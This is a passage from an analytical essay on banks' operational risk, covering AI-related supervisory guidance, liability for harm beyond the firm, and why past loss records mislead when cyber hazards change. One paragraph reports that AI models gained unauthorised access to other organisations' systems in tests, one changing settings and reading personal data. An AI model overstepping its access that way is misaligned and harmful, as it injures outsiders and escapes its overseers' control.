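The European Union went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2020 and EU lawmakers adopted in December 2022. The act has applied since 17 January 2025 and makes a bank's top management responsible for technology risk, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary breakdown. Banks must test their systems and report major incidents, and EU supervisors can directly oversee the technology suppliers on which much of the industry depends.

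In the act's preamble, EU lawmakers contrast this approach with earlier rules that mostly required banks to hold capital against technology risk. Capital can cover the losses from an attack but can't restore a bank's systems. The act also requires banks to record all technology incidents and significant cyber threats, including those that cost too little to count in the Basel loss data.

Cyber risk took about 13 years to go from a line on Basel's list to New York's rules, and about 20 to reach the EU act. The rules still arrived before any cyber attack had cost a bank as much as PPI cost Lloyds. Regulators acted on a few thefts, some narrow escapes and their own judgement about what might come next, without a long record of large losses. Recognition of conduct risk depended largely on such a record, even though the warnings were at least as clear.

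### Two ways to revise the list

By the late 2010s many banks had written their own, longer lists of risks. ORX, the association that pools banks' loss data, compared its members' lists and published a reference taxonomy in 2019. The taxonomy has sixteen top-level risks, while Basel has seven event types. The sixteen include conduct, model risk, information security (including cyber), third-party risk and data management.

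This makes it easier to give each risk an owner, but the categories overlap more. If a hacker steals money from a customer's account, the bank has to classify the loss as either external fraud or information security, and two banks could choose differently. Their figures would then be hard to compare, although comparison is one of the main reasons to have a common list.

The EBA took a different approach in the draft taxonomy it published for consultation in June 2024. It kept Basel's seven types at the top, revised the categories below them, and added attributes that a bank can attach to a loss of any type. These include technology risk, model risk, and environmental and social factors. The theft would stay under external fraud and also carry the technology risk attribute, so the bank could count it in both totals.

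The Basel Committee had already suggested something similar for climate change in a December 2022 note. A loss goes under damage to physical assets if a flood damages a branch, under clients, products and business practices if customers sue because the bank exaggerated how green an investment was, and under business disruption if extreme weather cuts the power and interrupts services. The Committee suggested that banks could, where feasible, flag losses that may have a climate-related cause.

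A flag lets a bank record a new cause of loss under its existing categories, so new records stay connected to older ones. It is also a weak form of recognition, because a bank can flag a loss only after it has occurred, and someone has to decide that climate change was the cause. Flagging does not require the bank to prevent losses, for example by moving a branch away from a river. The Committee has not added a similar note on AI to this standard.

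### Why US regulators left generative AI out

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by taking actions itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's general risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

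Suppose a bank introduces both a scorecard that estimates whether borrowers will default, and an AI agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. The model risk guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent, even though the agent can move money. The bank can also check the scorecard's estimates against actual defaults. The bank will probably record a loss as external fraud if the agent pays a forged invoice, or under execution if it pays a genuine invoice twice. Neither entry would show that AI was involved unless the bank had added its own flag.

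The exclusion can be read as a prudent decision to wait. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, argued that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expects other governance practices to support banks as they adopt generative and agentic AI. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), adds a technical reason. A bank can validate a credit model before using it because the model's behaviour is predictable. But outside suppliers keep updating generative models, and staff find uses for them that the developers never planned, so full validation in advance is nearly impossible. The article also warns that slow validation could keep banks from using AI to defend themselves while attackers use it freely.

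The technical argument is only partly convincing, because the agencies dealt with some of the same difficulties elsewhere in SR 26-2. They accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if the bank limits the model's use or watches the results more closely. They suggest comparing a model with others when examining its theory isn't practical. They also want banks to monitor suppliers' models even when the banks can't see the code. Banks could take similar steps with a generative model they can't fully validate, though validating it would still be difficult.

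The other reading is that the agencies left a gap where the risk is newest. The American Banker article that traced SR 11-7 to the crisis supports removing a framework that didn't fit but objects to removing it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. AI agents may work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, so an early mistake can pass through several systems and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

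The exclusion had less legal effect than either reading might suggest. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices, including unsafe uses of AI. The guidance sets out the expected standard of care for a bank's scorecard but gives only a general instruction for its payment agent.

### The missing request and the examiners' framework

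The agencies had planned to ask banks for more information before deciding what to do. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, the OCC said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. By early December, more than seven months after the bulletin, there was no public sign of it. Five agencies had announced an earlier request in the CFPB's *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views* in March 2021, before ChatGPT brought generative AI into wide use.

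The delay weakens the case for deferral, since the agencies can't learn much until they ask for answers. But they have been questioning banks privately. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an AI-related disruption. State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for their examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

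On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its own examiners, using a new official name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. Examiners should consider how AI adds to or changes existing risks, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

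Banks may also name an owner for each use of AI, list the systems and data it can reach, and decide when a person must step in or suspend it, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Still, it shows that AI can have owners, limits and controls without its own risk category. PPI losses had a risk category, but there was too little control over the sales. Measured by such controls, the gap in SR 26-2 had narrowed by November, at least for OCC-supervised banks that choose to follow the framework's suggestions.

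The framework is weaker on risks that several uses of AI share. SR 26-2 describes sound practice as assessing models together as well as individually, because shared data or assumptions can make several fail at once. But in the framework for AI, the OCC states that it does not require banks to add up AI risk across the bank. A bank might use one supplier's model to screen payments, answer customers and review loan applications, with a different owner for each use. A faulty update could disrupt all three on the same day, and each owner would report only one of the disruptions.

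## Losses to the firm and harms to everyone else

If a faulty update disrupts three of a bank's systems on the same day, each system's owner reports what the disruption cost the bank. Customers may have lost more. Suppose the update delays wages and benefits for 200,000 people over a weekend, and they lose €12m in late fees, emergency loans and missed shifts. Two of them can't pay for their medicine and end up in hospital. The software supplier pays customers €3m in compensation, and the bank pays them another €4m. The bank also pays an outside firm €1m to get payments moving again, and later recovers €2m from its insurer.

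Under the Basel rules, the bank has lost €3m, the €5m it paid out less €2m from insurance. The Basel Committee tells banks to leave out of their losses whatever a contractor pays when an outsourced service fails, so the supplier's €3m doesn't count. The €5m that customers never get back doesn't count either.

ISO 31000 ties risk to objectives, so the score under it depends on what the bank is trying to achieve. For a large bank, €3m is trivial if the board cares only about steady profits, but the weekend is a serious failure if the board has also promised that no customer will wait more than a day for wages.

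ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define risk differently in ISO/IEC Guide 51, their guidance for people who write safety standards. There, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, regardless of who bears the cost.

| Basis | What counts | The weekend's score |
|---|---|---|
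| Basel rules | Money the bank paid, less recoveries | €3m |
| ISO 31000 | Effect on the bank's objectives | Minor or serious, depending on the objectives |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Injury and physical damage | Two people in hospital |

Guide 51 does not count every loss to society, since it would leave out most of the customers' €12m. But it does count harm to people like the two patients, which is why Ziosi and colleagues give it priority over ISO 31000 for the most capable AI systems. They also leave out two of ISO 31000's risk treatments, transfer and acceptance, because neither reduces harm. For example, the bank's insurance treated part of the risk in ISO's sense but did not make customers any safer.

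### When the harm is bigger than the firm

The bank in this example could easily have paid for all the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses what happens when a firm can't. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay what a court orders.

Suppose a firm worth $10bn runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100bn of harm. The expected harm is $1bn. But the owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, so they expect to lose only 1 per cent of $10bn, or $100m. A $200m precaution that removes the risk would be well worth the money for society but not for the owners. In general, if p is the probability of the accident, H the harm and W the firm's worth, the expected harm is p × H and the owners' expected loss is p × min(W, H).

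| Precaution | Cost | Value to society | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $200m | $1bn | $100m |
| Cuts the harm from $100bn to $50bn | $50m | $500m | Nothing |
| Cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5% | $60m | $500m | $50m |

The owners would reject all three. They have no financial reason to halve the harm, because $50bn would ruin the firm as surely as $100bn. This matters for emergency plans and other measures that limit a disaster after it has started.

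By the same arithmetic, the firm has an incentive to take on dangerous business. A project that earns $150m and carries this risk is worth $50m to the owners after their expected loss, but it leaves society $850m worse off.

### Turning outside harm into a cost for the firm

A regulator can fine the firm for skipping a precaution before any accident happens. If a $150m fine is certain, it raises the cost of going without the $200m precaution from $100m to $250m, and the owners will buy it. The firm can still pay the fine then, whereas it may be unable to pay after a disaster. However, the regulator has to know which precaution to demand, and for a new hazard it may not.

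Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. This helps victims who could not have proved carelessness, but it does not raise the $10bn ceiling. Shavell found that ordinary negligence law, under which a careful firm pays nothing, can give a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care. Under strict liability, the precaution that costs $60m and halves the chance of an accident saves the owners $50m, so they skip it. Under negligence law, if a court would treat the precaution as sufficient care, it frees them from the whole expected loss of $100m, so they buy it. This depends on whether courts can say what sufficient care is, which is again hard with a new technology.

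Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that support for holding AI companies strictly liable was growing in late 2026. Kahn lists several drawbacks: strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

Compulsory insurance can remove the ceiling. If the law required $100bn of cover, a fair premium would be about $1bn without the $200m precaution and close to nothing with it, so the firm would be charged for the whole expected harm. But the insurer must be able to check whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium will be the same either way, and the insured firm will lose even its original $100m incentive to be careful. Someone must also be able to pay the $100bn. US nuclear law eases this problem by making reactor operators help pay for one another's accidents.

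### What liability did to PG&E

California courts hold electric utilities to a standard close to strict liability, under which a utility can have to pay for property its equipment burns even if it was not negligent. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, faced claims from a series of fires in October 2017. In November 2018, a worn, nearly century-old hook on one of PG&E's transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

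The harm that fires did to other people became a loss to PG&E itself, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 expecting fire liabilities of more than $30bn. It had about $1.4bn of liability insurance for the year of the Camp Fire. Its shares were worth about $36bn before the 2017 fires and about $4bn shortly before the filing.

The company changed its behaviour. In October 2019 it cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses during dangerous winds to keep its lines from starting fires, and in 2021 it announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of them. Its smaller neighbour, San Diego Gas & Electric, had acted earlier. Fires in 2007 led to about $2.4bn in settlements, a loss that San Diego Gas & Electric survived and could learn from. It then built a dense network of weather stations and began shutting off lines in high winds.

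Still, the threat of such a bill had not made PG&E replace the hook. Its lines also kept starting fires after it filed for bankruptcy, including the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned nearly a million acres.

Compensation also fell short. PG&E agreed to settlements worth $25.5bn, including $13.5bn for a trust that would pay individual victims. Half of the trust's funding was PG&E shares, so payments to people who had lost their homes depended partly on the recovery of the company that had caused the fires. By the end of 2024 the trust had been able to pay only about 70 per cent of each approved claim. Existing shareholders kept their shares, although new share issues heavily diluted them. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, for which the court fined it about $3.5m, the legal maximum.

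The shutoffs moved some of the harm from PG&E to its customers. PG&E pays if its line starts a fire, but customers bear most of the cost of a precautionary shutoff, including spoiled food, closed shops and medical equipment that stops working. Michael Wara, a climate policy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the October 2019 shutoff could cost customers more than $2bn. The shutoffs may still have been worth it, but the company was comparing its full cost from a fire with only a small part of the cost of a blackout.

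California then reduced the pressure that liability put on utilities. A 2019 law created a $21bn fund to help them pay future wildfire claims, with half of the money coming from customers. The state wanted a solvent company to supply electricity, and liability for all the harm could have bankrupted the company.

### When a bank's loss reaches other banks

Bank loss databases include a good deal of harm to outsiders, but only when someone made the bank pay for it. *Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, Curti and colleagues, 2020) examined operational losses that 26 large US bank holding companies reported to the Federal Reserve for 2002 to 2016. About 78 per cent of the total, or $216bn, fell under "clients, products and business practices", the Basel category that includes mis-selling. Much of that amount entered the data only because of lawsuits and regulators.

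The researchers mainly asked whether one bank's loss endangers the rest of the financial system, which the bank's own accounts cannot show. They used three measures based largely on share prices. One estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a severe market fall, and another estimates how much worse the whole system's extreme losses become when that bank is in distress. Larger operational losses were associated with higher systemic risk. A loss event in the top 1 per cent by size was associated with a rise of about two standard deviations in the bank's contribution to systemic risk.

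A large loss weakens the bank and can spread to other banks in at least two ways. They may have lent to the bank in trouble or share a payment system with it. Investors may also suspect that banks with similar systems and products have the same undiscovered problem. Competitors can gain some of the bank's customers and staff, but Berger and colleagues think this is unlikely to outweigh the damage. They found stronger effects for systemically important banks, for banks already close to distress, and during financial crises.

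Large losses are more common in bad times, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the bad times. The researchers controlled for other bank risks and used instrumental variables, a technique for telling cause from coincidence, and the result held. But their measures cover only the financial system, so they would barely reflect the harm to a customer who loses a house because of a bank's mistake.

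They suggest that capital requirements might rise more than proportionally with very large operational losses, the opposite of what the Basel multiplier does.

### Is the threat of ruin enough for AI developers?

Risk management that counts only the firm's own losses can be reasonably defended. A firm that would be ruined by causing a disaster has a reason to prevent it, even if it does not care about the victims. Its managers could also lose their careers or go to prison, which Shavell's calculation does not include. And ISO 31000 does not stop a board from making public safety one of its objectives, in which case harm to strangers counts in full.

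Outsiders can test this defence against the prospectus that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. US law requires a prospectus to list whatever could hurt investors. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the list covers concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round them.

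The problem in Shavell's example does not arise for a company this valuable. The share sale valued it at $1.5tn (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If a company of that size runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100bn of harm, and the law would make it pay, its owners' expected loss is the full $1bn, so they would buy the $200m precaution.

But the problem returns if the harm is larger. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2008 financial crisis cost the United States between $6tn and $14tn in lost output. A 1 per cent risk of causing $6tn of harm has an expected cost of $60bn, but the owners of a $1.5tn company would expect to bear at most $15bn of that. A $20bn precaution would look too expensive to them, even though it would save society an expected $60bn.

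Victims could collect far less than $1.5tn, because much of a company's market value depends on future profits that a disaster could destroy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at about $131bn and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800bn. In a bankruptcy, suppliers might compete with victims for the same money.

Insurance would not close the gap. Anthropic tells investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In that settlement, the law turned harm to outsiders, in this case authors, into a loss for an AI company. Copyright law already gave the authors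 a claim, and they could identify the copied books. People harmed by a cyber attack, however, might never learn which company's model the attacker had used.

Smaller harms can also fall only on those outside the firm. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. That person was harmed whether or not Anthropic ever pays for it.

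In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers shareholders' potential losses from AI but omits harms to everyone else. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks and found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. The criticism describes the prospectus fairly but is weak evidence about how Anthropic makes decisions, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. Mowshowitz thinks the company even played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

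Anthropic's legal form is better evidence that its board can adopt safety objectives. It is a public benefit corporation, and its charter requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public's benefit. Chakravorti notes that the company's disclosures on this duty describe effort more than results, and proposes a second document on risks to the public. The duty's effect also depends on who enforces it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely through a special class of shares, and says that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission.

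Competition weakens the defence further. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also lists a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to its own business. A failure at one AI company could therefore hurt its rivals, even though they had no power to prevent it, just as one bank's scandal can hurt other banks.

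Suppose the head of an AI company sees a 10 per cent chance that some developer will cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and thinks that slowing down alone would cut it to 9 per cent. The company would bear all the losses from slowing down but remove only a tenth of the danger. If every developer reasons this way, none slows down, although each would prefer that all of them did. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too.

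## When a changing hazard makes past losses a poor guide

Even a firm that recorded every loss, including other people's, could be misled by the record if the hazard had changed since.

Statisticians call a process stationary if its probability distribution stays the same over time. Water engineers have long assumed stationarity, which *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) describes as the idea that nature fluctuates within an "unchanging envelope of variability". Under this assumption, the height of the worst flood varies from year to year, but the chance of a flood above a given height stays the same, so engineers can estimate that chance from old river measurements.

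### What the assumption costs when it fails

Suppose a hazard causes losses of 1 unit in the first year and the losses double every year, reaching 512 units in the tenth. The ten-year total is 1,023 units, so the average is 102.3 a year. Losses in the eleventh year will be 1,024. An insurer that set its premiums by the average would collect about a tenth of what it had to pay out that year, even though its data were complete and accurate.

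Past averages are less misleading when the hazard changes more slowly. If losses grow by 10 per cent a year, the ten-year average falls about 39 per cent short of the next year's losses. The ten-year window in the Basel formula has the same weakness. *Op risk capital*, a Risk.net comment article, points out that by the time a loss leaves the window, it may relate to events two decades old.

### What a clean record proves

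If a hazard occurs at an average rate of λ times a year, the chance of no events in n years is e^(−nλ), which falls to 5 per cent when nλ is about 3. So after n years without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. Lowering the bound to one event in a hundred years takes 300 years without an event.

An analyst can collect 300 loss-free years faster by counting 300 similar firms for one year each, but only if the hazard affects each firm independently. If all 300 firms share a payment network, a year without a network failure counts as only one loss-free year for that hazard.

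The hazard must also be similar from year to year. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year and will be λ next year. It was λ/2 last year, λ/4 the year before, and so on, so the expected number of events over the whole past is about λ. If thirty years pass without an event, the same calculation gives an upper bound of three expected events next year. Under a constant hazard, a single year without an event would give the same bound, so the other 29 years of the record add almost nothing when the rate is doubling.

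If the rate grows by 10 per cent a year instead, thirty years without a loss are equivalent to about nine and a half at the current rate. If it grows by a fraction g each year, even an endless record without a loss is equivalent to only 1/g years.

### Repairing an old record

Actuaries rarely use raw averages of past losses. They often use trending, which means they restate old losses at today's prices and for today's number of insured properties, then project any remaining trend forward. The adjustment can be enormous. The hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 did roughly $100m of damage at the time. In *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, Pielke, Gratz and colleagues (2008) estimated that the same storm would have done $140bn to $157bn in 2005, adjusting for inflation, wealth and population.

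Changes in prices and in the number of houses can be measured, so adjusting past losses for them is fairly safe. Extending a trend in the hazard itself is riskier, because it assumes that whatever made the hazard grow will continue.

Another repair gives recent years more weight. An actuary might give each year half the weight of the year after it. This follows changes faster than a plain average, but the result is about as noisy as a three-year average, so a single freak loss can move the premium a great deal.

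A third method, credibility weighting, mixes a firm's own record with that of a wider class:

Estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × class average, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of years in the firm's record. The constant k is larger when a firm's losses vary a lot from year to year, and smaller when firms' underlying risks differ a lot. Suppose k is 15, and a firm with five years of records has lost $2m a year while similar firms have lost $4m. Z is 5/20, so the estimate is $3.5m a year. This weighting keeps a lucky firm from getting too large a discount. It doesn't help if the hazard is changing for the whole class, because both averages are then out of date.

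| Method | Forecast in the doubling example (actual losses 1,024) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | 102 | All the years are alike |
| Half as much weight for each earlier year | 342 | Change is slow |
| Credibility weighting, if the whole class has the same losses | 102 | The class average is still valid |
| Fitted growth trend | 1,024 | Growth continues at the same rate |

Extrapolating the trend gives the right answer here because the example was built to follow one. If growth stopped and losses stayed at 512, the forecast would be twice the actual losses.

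Hydrologists have had much the same argument about floods. Milly and colleagues wanted planners to abandon stationarity as the default, partly because the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure meant to last for decades. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, replied that short records rarely support a more complicated model. Each extra quantity to estimate adds uncertainty, so an analyst needs a reason from outside the data to believe in the trend. Climate scientists can offer one, because they know why a warmer atmosphere holds more water.

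### Hurricanes, where physics helped

Before 1992, property insurers commonly priced hurricane cover using long-run averages of past losses. No major hurricane had struck south Florida since 1965, and people had built many houses there in the meantime. Hurricane Andrew hit in August 1992, cost insurers about $15bn and helped bankrupt eleven of them.

Karen Clark's firm, Applied Insurance Research, had been selling an alternative since 1987, though few insurers relied on it. Its catastrophe model uses meteorology and the record of past storms to simulate thousands of years of storms. For each storm, it calculates the wind speed at every insured address. It then uses engineering studies and old claims to estimate the damage to each building, since a concrete house with shutters withstands wind better than a mobile home. It applies the terms of each policy to find what the insurer would pay.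 Sorting the simulated years by total cost gives a distribution of annual losses, which can include losses from a direct hit on Miami even if no insurer has a recent claim from one.

On the day Andrew struck, the firm estimated that insured losses could exceed $13bn. Many underwriters didn't believe it. After the claims came in, the industry widely adopted catastrophe models, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission to review the ones insurers used to justify their rates.

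These models still need records. Milly and colleagues thought that modelling could never replace observations, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*. Physics limits how strong a storm can get, but modellers take the number of storms a year largely from history, so they are again assuming stationarity. In 2006 Risk Management Solutions, another modelling firm, tried to correct for this by replacing the long-run average with a five-year forecast of hurricane activity, which raised expected insured losses by about 40 per cent along the Gulf coast and in Florida. No major hurricane then made landfall in the United States until 2017. The quiet decade may have been luck, so it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, and even a well-founded adjustment is hard to check.

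### Cyber losses, where the attacker adapts

When banks fix one weakness in their software, thieves look for another, whereas fitting storm shutters doesn't change where the next hurricane goes. Companies also keep replacing their technology, so analysts have nothing as steady as the physics of wind to build a model on. They have mostly had to look for trends in past records.

Two groups studied roughly the same decade of data breaches and reached different conclusions. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted regression models to a public list of US breaches and found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased over the decade. They found that heavy tails could explain the alarming headlines, because when sizes vary enormously, record-breaking breaches will occasionally occur without any trend.

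Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches*, focused on large breaches and found that the tail of the size distribution grew heavier between 2007 and 2015. They estimated that a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 10 million records. The chance would have been about 4 per cent with the tail they found for 2007 and the same maximum breach size.

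Both findings could be right, because most breaches are small and the typical one could stay the same while the largest got worse. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and expected that maximum to grow by half in five years. Within a year, Yahoo disclosed a theft affecting 500 million accounts, and later another affecting 3 billion. Both thefts had happened by 2014, so the data was missing the two most important breaches, and reweighting it could not have added them.

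Unlike those two studies, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 measured losses in money. It applied extreme value theory (statistics for the largest observations) to companies' reported losses and estimated that extreme losses had more than quadrupled in size since 2017, to $2.5bn.

### The attacks of late 2026

On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally meant for authorised security tests, with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to better ones. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and it found and exploited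 a flaw within 90 minutes.

Companies in Japan reported 1,256 breaches in fiscal 2025, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate, there would have been about 55 reports in the first 16 days of October 2026, but there were 830. Even the previous month was a poor guide, with 303 reports in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

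The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file separate reports. But the count excludes financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches as probably AI-assisted but doesn't give a share.

According to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, overseas hackers had found Japanese companies difficult targets because of the language, until AI removed that difficulty. If that explains the earlier calm, a Japanese company's ten years without a loss mainly reflected how few foreigners could write convincing Japanese. The 3/n bound would have looked reassuring until that protection disappeared, and the company's own loss record would have given no warning of the change.

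The number of known software flaws has also grown. By mid-November the 2026 count had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). FIRST, an international association of security teams, had predicted 66,000 for the year, and the count passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

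### Reasons for doubting the alarm

A known flaw does harm only if somebody exploits it. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. Hinton also cites researchers at Cisco Talos, who expect the surge in known flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

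If the share of published flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 per cent while the number published doubles, the number exploited also roughly doubles. Additions to the US government's own catalogue of exploited flaws grew more slowly, rising 37 per cent while published flaws rose 105 per cent, by Talos's count. The people who run Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, refuse to divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now issue official numbers for flaws, which raises the published total without any change in what attackers do. The median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen.

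The reassuring evidence also became outdated quickly. In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). As of 3 November, experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC reported the marked rise three weeks later.

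A stronger reason for calm is that the attacks are familiar. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and thought standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, notes that the automated tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, though future ones may be built for stealth. The NCSC's finding covers only attacks it knows about, which would tend to be the noisy ones.

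### Which parts of a record age

Data on attack frequency goes out of date fastest, as Japan's October shows. Data on attack methods doesn't stay current much longer. Analysts used to identify attackers by their tools, but hackers increasingly write new malware for each target, Johnson reports. The attackers can also change while the frequency stays the same. The UK handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before (Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*). In 2026 the rate was still about four a week, but most attacks now came from hostile governments rather than criminals, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Analysts can't rely on an attacker's skill to judge risk either. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse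 and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work.

The types of consequence should stay the same for longer. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). They will still steal data, take money and shut down systems. A company's old invoices for restoring its servers or notifying its customers therefore remain useful, once adjusted for prices and for how much data it now holds. They are a poorer guide to the largest possible loss, as the Yahoo thefts showed.

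Past failures may also remain useful as evidence of weak controls. Consistent with this, Curti and Migueis found a link between banks' past and later losses, and the NCSC found that the new attacks exploit old weaknesses. But a lack of past losses is no evidence that a control is safe, because an AI agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

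The regional bank can treat its forged invoices this way. Its log of past attempts is a poor forecast now that criminals can easily produce convincing emails in any language, so the bank needs to re-estimate the likelihood score. Phoning the supplier works just as well however convincing the email is, but staff will have to do it more often.

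## How insurers and companies look for risks not yet on their lists

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster's account after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. The caller had apparently used software to imitate the executive's voice. The loss was small, and insurers had almost no record of similar losses, but any company selling fraud insurance had reason to wonder whether more would follow.

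Insurers call a danger at this stage an emerging risk. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, uses the term for new or changing risks that are hard to quantify and whose possible effect on business is not yet sufficiently taken into account (Insurance Journal, 2015). In 2023 ISO published ISO/TS 31050, which complements ISO 31000 with guidance on emerging risks. WTW's *ISO 31050 introducing the risk intelligence cycle for emerging risks* (2024) describes these risks as lacking both data and verifiable knowledge.

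### From a news story to a decision

If an underwriter reads about the cloned voice, the insurer first needs a way to collect that observation. At Swiss Re, underwriters, client managers and risk experts post what they have noticed on an internal crowdsourcing platform called SONAR.

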